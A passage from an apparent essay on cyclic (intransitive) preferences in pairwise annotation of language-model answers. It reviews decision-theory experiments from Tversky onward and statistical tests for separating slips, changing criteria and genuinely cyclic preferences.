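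Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that transitivity is normally a compelling requirement, but list situations in which cyclic choices make sense. Their clearest case is a bet on a race between two runners. Runners' times can vary so that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A gambler should then bet on the usual winner of each race, and won't pay to switch to C in a race between A and B, because C isn't running. Butler and Blavatskyy's portfolios, where the reward goes to whoever picks the higher earner, have the same structure. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that choosing a pie is different, because the pleasure depends mainly on the pie one eats and much less on whether it was better than the other one.

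When a response is written for a particular user, its value depends less on the rejected answer, which the user usually never sees. The other answer matters more when a developer wants to win votes on a site such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors see both answers.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit's list also includes choices on behalf of a group, since majority preferences can cycle. An annotator told to choose for "users" in general may imagine several readers and side with most of them. Specifying one user removes this justification for intransitive choices. For a single person comparing options on several attributes, Bar-Hillel and Margalit offer a weaker defense. They compare rules such as the lexicographic semiorder to rounding in arithmetic, because the rules save effort and their errors mostly affect options that are nearly equal. On this account, a busy annotator can reasonably use such a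 rule, but some of the resulting verdicts are still wrong.

Baumann goes further and argues that cyclic preferences can be fully rational. In one example, Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. An extra $2 hardly matters to Fred, so he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti. An extra $4 does matter, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca. Baumann values each step up in taste at 0.3, and counts an extra $2 as 0.001 against a meal and an extra $4 as 0.799 against it. Each single step up is then a net gain of 0.299, but going from pizza straight to saltimbocca gains 0.6 and loses 0.799. This is an additive difference model with a curved function for money. Baumann rejects the suggestion that Fred should value each meal separately, arguing that nothing has an absolute desirability and people can only judge one option against another.

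That defense is much less convincing for someone judging on another person's behalf. If the town's officials act on one of the answers, the harm they suffer from its errors depends on the errors in that answer, not on how many more errors it has than an answer they never saw. A second error might do far more damage than the first, but a curve applied to each answer's own errors still gives that answer a single score, and ranking answers by such scores cannot produce a cycle. Fred's cycle needs a curve applied to the gap between two options, which the officials never experience.

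Baumann's argument also concerns what a person may prefer, and Baumann grants that someone can rationally prefer the worse of two things without knowing it is worse. An annotator asked which answer is *better* for the officials has to meet a stricter standard. Baumann also rules out cycles that include both good and bad options, because a bad option would have to beat a good one somewhere. So even on Baumann's view, an annotator whose cycle contains both a useful answer and a dangerous one has made a mistake.

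Some comparisons may have no right answer. Sher, McKenzie and colleagues (2022), in *Rational Choice in Context*, point out that people can respond differently in different contexts without any response being wrong, unless the options have a complete ranking. *Choices without preferences* (2025) calls the assumption that people's preferences are complete "neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible". The officials might need both reliable costs and a full account of planning law, with nothing in their situation to determine how to trade one off against the other. An annotator forced to choose would then have to pick an answer even though neither is better. A cycle of such picks involves no error about what the officials need, but it doesn't show which answer would serve them best.

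### Unstated standards and unsettled comparisons

A simple change to the guidelines would remove the cycle over the cost estimates. Nobody told the annotator whether to check figures that have no source. If the guidelines required the annotator to check the cost estimate in every answer, the annotator would find B's error in both of B's comparisons, and B would presumably lose both. C would still beat A on clarity, so the order would be C, A, B.

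Clearer criteria have had mixed success in experiments. Kivetz and Simonson asked people to rate how important each attribute was before they chose. They estimated cycle rates by multiplying the choice shares of three separate groups, and the estimate fell from 31% to 20% for computers but only from 29% to 28% for yogurts. They also cite Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), who found that people gave extra weight to the attribute two options shared. Warnings, feedback, payment for equal weighting and detailed information about the range of scores failed to reduce this tendency. Carlson and Bond (2006) propose showing people the possible levels of each attribute so that they form opinions about the levels before seeing any options. An annotator could likewise decide how serious an unsourced cost estimate is before seeing either answer.

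Clearer instructions should not resolve a comparison that has no settled answer. Annotators who understand and apply the same criteria will still disagree, or one annotator will change the verdict on a second reading without finding anything new. A small improvement can help distinguish this from a tie. If A and C are equally good for the officials, rewriting a few of A's clumsy sentences should make A better than C. If the annotator still can't choose, the two were probably hard to compare rather than equal. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) separates indifference from indecision by comparing choices people must make with choices they may decline.

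Showing annotators their cycles and asking them to reconsider is a poor test. As Bar-Hillel and Margalit note, most people want their choices to be transitive and will revise them when someone points out a cycle, so an annotator may reverse whichever verdict is easiest to give up. A new guideline can also end a cycle without anyone learning anything about the user. A rule that accuracy always outranks clarity would put A above C even if A were only slightly more accurate. If the officials' needs don't determine that priority, the project has made the choice for them.

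## Cycles from error and from changing criteria

An annotator who applies a cyclic rule without error produces the same cycle every time the same three responses come up. Other cycles appear once and don't recur. An annotator with a stable ranking may misread a figure or lose concentration on the last page, and one wrong verdict can turn the ranking into a cycle. An annotator may also care most about accuracy one day and clarity the next, and judgments from the two days can form a cycle even if the annotator ranks the responses consistently on each day. The recorded labels can be the same in all three cases: A over B, B over C, and C over A.

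### Cycles from slips

Let P(AB) be the chance that an annotator picks A over B. If the three verdicts are independent, the chance of a cycle is

P(AB)P(BC)P(CA) + P(BA)P(CB)P(AC)

with one product for each direction of the cycle. For an annotator who flips coins, each product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, and the two add up to the 25% given in the first section.

Suppose the choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, and the annotator picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 on each pair, and they multiply, so the annotator picks A over C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. The chance of a cycle is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90, or 11.25%. If the annotator instead picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, they pick A over C almost 99% of the time, and only about 2% of triads are cycles.

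A cycle rate therefore depends on the responses as well as the annotator. The same careful annotator will produce more cycles when comparing three reports of similar quality than when comparing a good one, a mediocre one and a bad one.

In a Bradley–Terry model, both directions of a cycle are equally likely, but other kinds of error can favor one direction. Suppose an annotator always ranks three outputs A, B, C, but slips on 10% of verdicts between neighbors and 30% of verdicts between A and C, perhaps because their very different layouts make them confusing to compare. The cycle with A over B, B over C and C over A then has a 24% chance of occurring (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3), while the opposite cycle has a chance of less than 1%. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, warns against treating such an imbalance as proof of intransitive preferences. Uneven slips might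 also explain the imbalance between cycle directions that Kivetz and Simonson found with incomplete product descriptions.

### Cycles from changing criteria

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, tell the story of Jim, a doctoral student who meets his advisor three times a week. Each time, he offers her two of three meeting places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). After 30 offers of each pair, she has picked A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times, and C over A 20 times, so Jim begins to doubt that she is rational.

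His advisor explains that she always picks the place closest to where she is teaching, which changes from day to day. From closest to farthest, the places rank A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. A is therefore closer than B on two of her three teaching days, B is closer than C on two, and C is closer than A on two. She uses the same criterion throughout, and the distances on any single day can't form a cycle.

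Her three rankings match those of the three annotators who disagreed about the heat-pump answers in the first section. One annotator could hold all three at different times, putting accuracy first after finding a false claim in another task, completeness first after rereading the guidelines, and clarity first at the end of a long day.

If that annotator draws one of the three rankings afresh for each pair, each of the verdicts A over B, B over C and C over A has a chance of 2/3. The chance of a cycle in either direction is (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 8/27 + 1/27, or one third. The annotator therefore produces more cycles than someone who flips a coin for each pair, despite following a transitive ranking in every judgment. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives 8/27, or about 30%, as the highest rate at which independent draws from transitive rankings can produce a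 cycle in one particular direction.

If the annotator keeps one ranking for all three pairs, no cycles occur. If the annotator judges two pairs with one ranking and draws again before the third, the cycle rate is 2/9, or 22%. A project that spreads a triad over several days will therefore find more cycles of this kind than one that schedules the three pairs together.

This differs from the changes of standard in the previous section, where the pair itself determined what the annotator noticed. Those cycles return whenever the pairs return. When the criteria change for reasons unrelated to the pair, a second pass over the same triad often gives a different result:

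| Annotator | Chance of a cycle | Chance that a second pass repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Flips coins | 25% | 12.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, 75%, 75% and 90% | 11% | 6% |
| Bradley–Terry, 90%, 90% and 99% | 2% | 1% |
| Draws a ranking for each pair | 33% | 27% |
| Follows a cyclic rule without slips | 100% | 100% |

Researchers need repeated verdicts from the same person to tell these explanations apart, because any of these annotators could have produced the cycle in a single pass over a triad.

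### A small set of repeated labels

Suppose an annotator called Ines judges the three heat-pump answers in 12 sessions. In each session she goes through all three pairs twice, with other work in between, which makes 24 passes.

| Sessions | Ranking she follows | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | picks C over A in one pass |
| 4 | B, C, A | picks C over B in one pass |
| 4 | C, A, B | picks B over A in one pass |

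She picks A over B 15 times out of 24, B over C 15 times, and C over A 17 times. Only one of her 24 passes is a cycle, the one in which she picked C over A against her ranking of A, B, C. But if a researcher drew each of the three verdicts independently from a random pass, about 32% of the resulting triads would be cycles.

### Counting cyclic triads

In 1940 the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith proposed judging a person's reliability by counting the cycles in one complete set of comparisons. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use their method on language models that rank people for housing or emergency care. If n responses win s₁, s₂, … sₙ comparisons, the number of cyclic triads is

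T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − [s₁(s₁ − 1)/2 + … + sₙ(sₙ − 1)/2]

The first term is the number of triads, and the bracket is the number of triads without a cycle. Each triad without a cycle has exactly one response that beats the other two, and a response with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triads. The largest possible number of cycles, T_max, is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The *coefficient of consistence* is 1 − T/T_max, which is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

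With three responses T_max is 1, so each pass scores either 1 or 0. Ines scores 1 on 23 of her 24 passes, even though her ranking changes from session to session. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend measuring stability across runs separately. A judge who picks a random ranking for each run and follows it has a coefficient of 1 but no stability. Stability can also be perfect when the verdicts are cyclic, if the judge repeats the same ones every time.

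With more responses, the coefficient can exaggerate a single mistake. If an annotator ranking five responses reverses two adjacent ones, no cycles result. Reversing the best and the worst creates three cycles, one for each response in between, and lowers the coefficient to 0.4. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with 102 options, in which one reversed verdict creates either one cycle or 100, depending on the pair.

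Coefficients for different numbers of responses are not comparable. Coin flips score 0.75 on average with three responses, 0.5 with five, and close to 0 with very many. The share of triads that are cycles is easier to interpret, because coin flips average 25% for any number of responses. The count of cycles applies only when the judge never declares a tie. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends it to ties, which raise the largest possible number of inconsistent triads among four options from two to four.

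Statistical software can compare the number of cycles with the number expected from random choice, as R Documentation's *circular* page describes. This can show that an annotator isn't guessing, but only if a single set of verdicts covers at least six responses. With five responses, coin flips produce a ranking without cycles 12% of the time, so even a set with no cycles would not pass the usual 5% test. With six responses, which make 15 pairs, they do so 2% of the time.

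Comparing how often an annotator's judgments form cycles with the rate expected by chance cannot show that the annotator's preferences are transitive. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), the technical companion to Regenwetter and colleagues' paper, points out that a test that only checks whether cycles are more common than chance would classify a person who guesses at random as transitive.

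### Comparing majorities

*Weak stochastic transitivity* applies to repeated choices. It requires that an annotator who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. Tversky used this standard in his experiments. Ines's totals violate it, because she picks A over B in 15 of 24 passes and B over C in 15 of 24, but A over C in only 7 of 24.

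A clear violation rules out any model in which the annotator has one fixed ranking and errs on fewer than half the verdicts for each pair, including every Bradley–Terry model. But the annotator's ranking may have changed over time, and Jim's mistake was to overlook this possibility. Adding up one person's verdicts over time can create a cycle, just as adding up several people's votes can.

Satisfying the condition also proves little. Birnbaum describes a person who follows a cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time, and the ranking A, B, C the rest of the time. This person picks A over B, B over C and A over C two thirds of the time, which looks like an ordinary ranking with some noise.

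The test also produces false alarms when responses are about equally good. An annotator who flips coins has about a 15% chance of picking A over B at least 15 times out of 24, so Ines's totals are weak evidence even of a majority cycle. If an annotator is indifferent among three responses, the majorities form a cycle in about a quarter of cases, no matter how many verdicts are collected. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that a forced choice makes this problem worse, because people who see no difference must still pick something.

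At a minimum, the test needs the same person to give several independent verdicts on each of the three pairs. Tversky's main experiment and Regenwetter and colleagues' replication both had 20 per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues considered their statistical method unusable for another experiment that had only three per pair.

### The triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a *mixture model*, in which each choice follows some transitive ranking, but different choices may follow different rankings. The chance of picking A over B is then the total share of rankings with A above B. Any such mixture must satisfy the triangle inequality from the previous section:

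P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

Ines's totals give 0.625 + 0.625 − 0.292, or 0.96, so changing rankings can explain them. Jim's advisor is exactly at the limit, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

Jim considers switching to the advisor of another student, Bob. That advisor picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These numbers look much more orderly and satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1 for choices drawn from transitive rankings. If his choices came from such rankings, B would rank above A 10% of the time, and C above B 10% of the time. A would therefore rank above B and B above C at least 80% of the time, so he would pick A over C at least that often. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that, of the two advisors, only Bob's gives reason to question his rationality.

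Even that conclusion depends on people never slipping. Birnbaum gives an example with the same percentages, in which a person always ranks the options A, B, C but slips unevenly, as described at the beginning of this section, making mistakes on 30% of the verdicts between A and C and on 10% for each of the other two pairs. Bob's advisor may have been careless when offered A and C.

The inequality can also miss real cycles. Suppose another annotator, Paul, judges the same answers on the same schedule:

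| Sessions | Verdicts he favors | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A over B, B over C, C over A | picks B over A in one pass and C over B in another |
| 4 | B over A, C over B, A over C | picks C over A in one pass |

Paul and Ines have the same totals (15, 15 and 17 out of 24), so no test that uses only totals can tell them apart. However, 21 of Paul's 24 passes are cycles.

The contrast is based on two invented datasets in Birnbaum's 2011 paper. In one, all 100 repetitions follow a ranking, and in the other, all 100 are cycles. The totals are almost the same in both.

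Few people would reverse a whole cycle as Paul does, but the inequality can also miss a more ordinary case. An annotator who cycles in half of all sessions and follows the ranking C, B, A in the other half picks A over B half the time, B over C half the time, and never A over C. The sum is exactly 1, which the inequality allows.

Testing the mixture model requires the same data as comparing majorities. In simulations with five options and 20 verdicts per pair, Regenwetter and colleagues' test rejected the model in 77% of cases where it was false. The test assumes that verdicts are independent, so experimenters put unrelated choices between the repeats. Birnbaum doubts that this is enough. In Regenwetter and colleagues' data, 15 of 18 participants agreed with themselves less as the repeats got further apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted.

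### Separating slips from true preferences

Birnbaum's alternative, the *true-and-error model*, uses the order in which verdicts arrive. It assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed during a short session but may change between sessions. If someone reverses a verdict within a session, the model treats the reversal as a slip. With an error rate e for a pair, the chance that two verdicts in the same session disagree is

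2e(1 − e)

because the person must slip on one verdict and not on the other. If 18% of repeats disagree, for example, the error rate is 10%. The model estimates a separate rate for each pair, so it can accommodate someone who finds A and C especially hard to compare.

Verdicts on three pairs can form eight patterns, so two passes can produce 64 combinations. Birnbaum fits a model to the frequencies of these combinations to estimate the error rates and the share of each of the eight true patterns. He then refits the model with the shares of the two cyclic patterns set to zero. If the fit becomes much worse, transitive preferences with errors can't explain the data.

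Over 12 sessions, Ines and Paul each reverse one verdict per pair, an error rate of about 4.4%. Slips at that rate should produce about one cycle in Ines's 24 passes, and she has exactly one. Paul gives the same cycle in both passes of nine sessions. Someone with a transitive ranking would have about a 0.2% chance of doing that in a given session, because it requires making the same slip twice. Under the model, Paul therefore has cyclic preferences and Ines has changing rankings, although their totals are the same.

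The model's weak point is its assumption that preferences stay fixed within a session. If an annotator changes criteria between two passes on the same afternoon, the model counts the change as an error, even though the annotator has not made a mistake. Birnbaum reports simulations in which the test still reached the right conclusion when preferences changed within sessions. Regenwetter and colleagues also object to error models in general when someone picks each option about half the time, because an error rate near 50% hardly describes a preference.

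To fit the model to one person, researchers must present each pair at least twice per session over many sessions. Twelve sessions are enough to illustrate the reasoning but too few to estimate the whole model reliably. Birnbaum used 30 sessions and four sets of three gambles, and checked the results by simulation because the samples were small. Researchers can also test many people in one session each, but this measures how common cyclic preferences are in the group rather than how often one person has them.

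### Using response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use response times as well as choices to assess whether a cycle comes from error. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better, and errors are more likely when the options seem close. Cycles caused by error should therefore include some slow judgments, and a cycle made up of fast ones is harder to attribute to error.

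Their formal test counts the verdicts for A and for B within every time limit. It reveals a preference for A over B if the count for A is never lower than the count for B and is higher for at least one limit. If fast verdicts reflect strong impressions, A then has at least as many verdicts as B above every level of strength, so the average impression must favor A. The test's only further assumption about the errors is that they average out to zero.

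Suppose Ines and Paul took these times over their 24 verdicts on A and B:

| Verdicts given within | 4 min | 6 min | 8 min | 10 min | 12 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, for A | 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| Ines, for B | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Paul, for A | 2 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Paul, for B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Ines picks A more often, but her verdicts for B come first, so the test doesn't establish which she prefers. Paul's verdicts for A stay ahead of those for B throughout, so the test shows that he prefers A. If his times on the other two pairs follow the same pattern, the test shows that his preferences form a cycle.

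Ines's decision times are what we would expect if her ranking changes. When she prefers A to B, the two are neighbors in her ranking, but when she prefers B to A, they are at opposite ends. Her verdicts for B are therefore rarer but faster, because the preference is stronger. Changing rankings can produce a majority cycle, in which she usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But if she scores the answers at each moment, her average leads for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

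The test requires repeated verdicts on every pair, with reliable response times. In an earlier version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) used one dataset with 12 verdicts per pair in each of four conditions and another with 20 per pair. The test revealed a preference for 57% of choices in the first dataset and 77% in the second. If it reveals no preference for even one pair in a triad, a cycle in that triad may be real or may come from noise.

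Response times are harder to interpret for long outputs than for gambles. Someone choosing between two gambles reads a few numbers and spends most of the time deciding, while an annotator comparing two long reports spends most of it reading. A fast verdict may only mean that the annotator skimmed. It would help to start timing when the annotator finishes reading, but many annotators form an opinion while they read.

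Repeating judgments also takes much longer with long outputs than with gambles. Birnbaum's participants made 780 choices between gambles in under two hours. At 10 to 15 minutes a pair, the 72 verdicts from Ines would take 12 to 18 hours, all for one triad. She would also recognize the answers and might remember her earlier verdicts. If she repeated a slip from memory, the true-and-error model would count it as a true preference, and a cycle that began as a mistake would look real. A project can include a few repeated triads in its ordinary work, but it can't easily collect enough repetitions to diagnose one annotator's judgments of one triad.

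## What experiments on individual choice have found

Psychologists have collected many repeated judgments from individuals, mostly by asking people to choose between gambles. Tversky listed seven preference experiments from 1953 to 1962, none of which had found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. For his own experiments, he designed options that were likely to produce cycles in people who follow a lexicographic semiorder. His experiments could show that some people have cyclic preferences, but not how common such preferences are.

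### Five gambles

Tversky used five gambles, A to E. A offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, and each step toward E raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. The average payoff rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Each gamble had its own card, which showed the prize in dollars and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, without numbers. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighboring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to take the better chance when choosing between A and E.

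He first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, who chose three times between each pair of neighbors and three times between A and E. To qualify, a student had to prefer the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighboring pairs, and the better chance of winning between A and E. Eight students, or 44%, qualified. Someone choosing at random would have qualified 16% of the time.

The eight students came back once a week for five weeks. In each session they judged all ten pairs four times, mixed with choices between other gambles, so each student judged every pair 20 times. They were paid only what they won by playing one of the gambles they had chosen. Six of the eight students' majority preferences formed cycles, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky's statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them.

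In an interview afterwards, one student accurately described the strategy as taking the bigger prize when two gambles are close and the better chance when they are far apart. When asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, the student answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

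The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave the screening test to 36 other students with three sets of gambles. Thirteen qualified with the original set, 6 with a set that doubled the gaps in the chance of winning, and 8 with a set that cut the gaps in the prize to 10 cents. The last two figures are close to what random choice would produce.

### College applicants

Tversky's other experiment is much closer to judging a language model's responses. Thirty-six undergraduates chose which of two college applicants to admit, based on percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The instructions said that ability mattered most, that the other two qualities had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. The ranks appeared on a graph, so small differences in ability were hard to judge.

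For the screening, Tversky made up a series of ten applicants. From each one to the next, ability rose by 3 points while stability fell by 6 and social facility by 10. Each student judged all 45 pairs once. Fifteen students qualified because they mostly chose the less able applicant when the two were adjacent in the series and the more able one when they were far apart. For each of these students, Tversky estimated how large the gap in ability had to be before it decided the choice. He then made up new sets of five applicants to suit the different thresholds. About two weeks later, each of the fifteen judged all ten pairs in one set three times.

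If the majority of the three choices counts as a student's preference, 14 of the 15 students produced at least two cycles among the ten triads. Over all students, 31% of triads were cyclic. Tversky calculated that transitive preferences with random variation would give 20%, and a lexicographic semiorder 30%. Adding up the students' choices gives a pattern much like that of one student from the gamble experiment:

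| Distance between the options | Gambles: how often one student chose the bigger prize | Applicants: how often the 15 students chose the less able one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 81% | 78% |
| 2 steps | 65% | 50% |
| 3 steps | 43% | 18% |
| 4 steps | 15% | 4% |

The students chose on behalf of a college, using three attributes with a stated order of importance, and annotators often work under similar conditions. But Tversky selected both the students and the applicants to produce cycles, and his instructions gave the students a reason to ignore small gaps in ability. The later dispute over his findings has been almost entirely about the gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues couldn't use the applicant experiment in their reanalysis, and Ranyard and colleagues note that Tversky never returned to it.

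### Could transitive preferences explain the results?

Tversky's significance test was faulty because weak stochastic transitivity only sets limits on choice probabilities, and the usual test is unreliable when the best-fitting probabilities lie exactly at a limit. Regenwetter and colleagues report that when Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985, only one of the eight students violated the condition significantly. Ranyard and colleagues applied a more accurate method to the same data and found that three did.

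Regenwetter and colleagues instead applied the triangle inequality, which allows for rankings that change over time. Six of the eight students exceeded its limit. One did so clearly, a second was on the border of significance, and the other four exceeded it by so little that chance could explain the excess.

Regenwetter and colleagues also object that Tversky "cherry-picked" his participants. If the ten students he screened out had all been transitive, one significant result among 18 people would be about what a 5% test produces by chance. Tversky had argued, correctly, that screening has no bearing on whether a particular student cycles in later sessions. But because of the screening, the rate of six out of eight can't be used to estimate how many people cycle in general.

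To avoid this problem, Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't screened. They raised the prizes to match inflation and added two new sets of gambles, one with equal average payoffs and one with prizes such as movie rentals and coffees. Each student made 818 choices on a computer. One student violated the triangle inequality significantly with both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did with the other prizes.

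Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, tested far more people but asked for each choice only twice. They gave Tversky's gambles to 417 students and a version with prizes 100 times as large to another 327, with the chances of winning shown as numbers. On gambles A, C and E, five of the 417 students produced the predicted cycle both times, and five produced the opposite cycle both times. With the larger prizes, one student repeated the predicted cycle and one repeated the opposite cycle. Using a true-and-error model to allow for slips, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that 5% of the first group and 1% of the second had cyclic preferences on these three gambles. In both groups, more than half of the students took the better chance of winning whenever they gave the same answer twice.

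Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspected that Tversky's discs had affected his results, so they tested 661 more people with pie charts on a screen, half of them labeled with numbers. The estimated rate of cyclic preferences was about 6% without numbers and between 1% and 2% with them. They attribute this to some people being unable to see the difference between two similar slices and so choosing the bigger prize, which can produce a cycle even in a person who weighs chances and prizes sensibly. However, they also cite an experiment by Budescu and Weiss in which 4 of 11 people who read the gambles as text met Tversky's screening criterion, so the charts may not fully explain the cycles.

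Birnbaum and Gutierrez also found evidence against Tversky's choice rules. Under a lexicographic semiorder or an additive difference model, an attribute that is the same for both options has no effect on the choice. They offered a risky gamble, which paid $7.25 or $1.25, and a safe one, which paid $4.25 or $3.25. Most people chose the safe gamble when both had a 5% chance of the larger amount, and the risky one when both had a 95% chance. Of the 37 students who met Tversky's criterion for cycles, 26 reversed their choices this way every time. This objection may not extend to other kinds of options, because the value of a prize depends on the chance of winning it, but when two answers are equally accurate, the importance of clarity needn't depend on how accurate they are.

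### Why similar data yield different verdicts

Ranyard and colleagues defended Tversky's conclusion by testing which model best predicts each person's choices. They fitted two versions of their simplified additive difference model to data from Tversky's experiment and four replications. In the first version, preference changes steadily with the distance between two gambles, and the second adds a threshold. The five studies began with 116 people, but 26 failed a screening test and left no usable data. For 35% of the 116, the evidence strongly favored a form of one of these models that produces majority cycles. For 23%, it favored a form that also violates the triangle inequality. The version without a threshold explained most of the majority cycles better, which suggests that most people with such cycles weighed both attributes even when the gaps were small.

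The verdicts on the same people vary with the method:

| Analysis | Violations among Tversky's 8 screened students | Violations among Regenwetter and colleagues' 18 unscreened students |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity, original test | 5 | not used |
| Weak stochastic transitivity, 1985 correction | 1 | not used |
| Weak stochastic transitivity, more accurate test | 3 | 0 |
| Triangle inequality | 1, and a borderline case | 1 |
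| Best model produces majority cycles | 6 | 4 |
| Best model also violates the triangle inequality | 3 | 1 |

Much of the disagreement is about what to conclude when both kinds of model fit. The choices of the first student in Tversky's experiment, shown in the table of distances above, violate the triangle inequality by an amount that chance would produce about a third of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore count the student as compatible with transitive preferences. Ranyard and colleagues' model also fits, and it predicts the student's choices in all ten pairs with only two adjustable numbers. The triangle inequality only sets limits and allows almost any pattern within them, so it doesn't predict the choices in each pair.

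Ranyard and colleagues compared the two models using Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the observed choices are under one model than under the other, averaged over all the settings each model allows. For this student, the choices are more than 10,000 times as probable under the additive difference model as under the changing rankings model. This is strong evidence that the additive difference model describes the choices better than a very loose form of the alternative. A specific theory of which rankings people switch between, and how often, might do much better than that loose form.

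Ranyard and colleagues also showed that majority cycles are predictable. In four of the experiments, they used a pretest or a separate set of choices to predict who would have them. They found strong support for majority cycles in 20 of the 29 people they predicted would have them, and in only 5 of the 31 they expected to be transitive. Random slips would not produce cycles in the same people twice. But someone who regularly switches between criteria might well have majority cycles on both occasions, so these predictions don't show whether the person's preferences are cyclic at any one moment.

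Birnbaum and Gutierrez report much lower rates partly because they counted only cycles that remained after allowing for slips and for differences between people, while Ranyard and colleagues' 35% includes people whose rankings may have changed. Birnbaum and Gutierrez's participants also saw clearer displays and mostly had a strong preference for the better chance, so they were unlikely to choose by prize when the chances were close. These experiments make it likely that a minority of people cycle on these gambles when small differences are hard to see, but they don't support a single rate that would apply to other options.

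### Gambles built to provoke cycles

Butler and Pogrebna designed 11 triads of gambles similar to the portfolios that each usually earn more than the next. Each gamble had three equally likely prizes. A hundred students at the University of Warwick chose between all the pairs twice, with a ranking task and some unrelated choices in between. They later received the outcome of one randomly drawn question in cash.

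On one triad, which served as a control, students cycled only 6% of the time. On the other ten the average was 26.5%, hardly more than coin flips would give, but the average hides large differences. The most extreme triad consisted of these gambles:

- X pays £15, £15 or £3.
- Y pays £10 for certain.
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5.

Students cycled on this triad 60% of the time. Rankings that change between choices can produce cycles at most a third of the time. Someone with a fixed ranking who gets each pair right more often than not can't cycle more than half the time, however unevenly the errors are spread across the pairs. Of the 100 students, 26 produced the same cycle twice, compared with about three expected if they had chosen by coin flip. Across the ten triads, the students who changed their answers least between the two rounds produced more cycles than the others, so carelessness is a poor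 explanation.

In most of these cycles, students preferred Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more would make the opposite choice in each pair. Butler and Pogrebna attribute this difference to the average payoffs, which were higher for the riskier gambles. Their results are good evidence that cycles exist, but not that people choose by counting the attributes on which each option wins.

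The students' rankings of the three gambles also disagreed with their pairwise choices. Almost half of them ranked Y first, although only about a third chose Y over Z when they saw just those two. Ranking Y first means placing it above Z, so some students must have ordered Y and Z differently in the two tasks.

In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) separated slips from true preferences in these data. He found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three of the 11 triads, with estimated rates of 34%, 38% and 51%. The average estimate over all 11 was 18%. The 51% estimate, for the triad with X, Y and Z, is less secure because the model fitted that triad's data poorly. In a later paper, Birnbaum counts four triads with cyclic preferences instead of three.

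In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) used these designs again with 220 people, who judged each problem four times, and estimated that about 3% of preferences were cyclic. Birnbaum also summarizes a smaller experiment, in which 22 people responded 60 times to each problem from the four triads. Most were transitive. One person followed the cycle that favors the more likely winner, and six others were intransitive on at least one triad at least part of the time. With 7 of 22 people showing some intransitivity, whether such cycles look rare depends partly on whether one counts the people who ever have them or the share of preferences that are cyclic.

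The smaller experiment also shows how a long series of similar problems can affect judgment. Birnbaum included some problems in which one gamble was at least as good as the other whichever marble came out of an urn, and better for some marbles. Five people chose the worse gamble more than half the time, and two of them did so in all 60 trials, although their other choices were consistent and almost perfectly transitive. Birnbaum suspects that they got into the habit of picking whichever gamble looked safer. Tests for cycles can miss errors caused by such a habit.

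Tailoring the options to each person doesn't guarantee cycles either. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) designed gambles for each participant to give intransitive preferences the best chance of appearing, but saw few cycles. Butler and Pogrebna cite these findings as compatible with transitive preferences and some noise. Tversky also fitted the applicants to his students' thresholds and got very different results, but he had first selected students who seemed to have a threshold.

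### Spouses and products

Evidence from choices between options other than gambles is more relevant to long responses, but there is much less of it. In May's 1954 experiment, people chose between hypothetical spouses who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen people, 27% of the total, made choices that formed a cycle, which is about the share expected from random choice. But all 17 cycles ran in the direction predicted if people pick the option that is better on more attributes, and random choice would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

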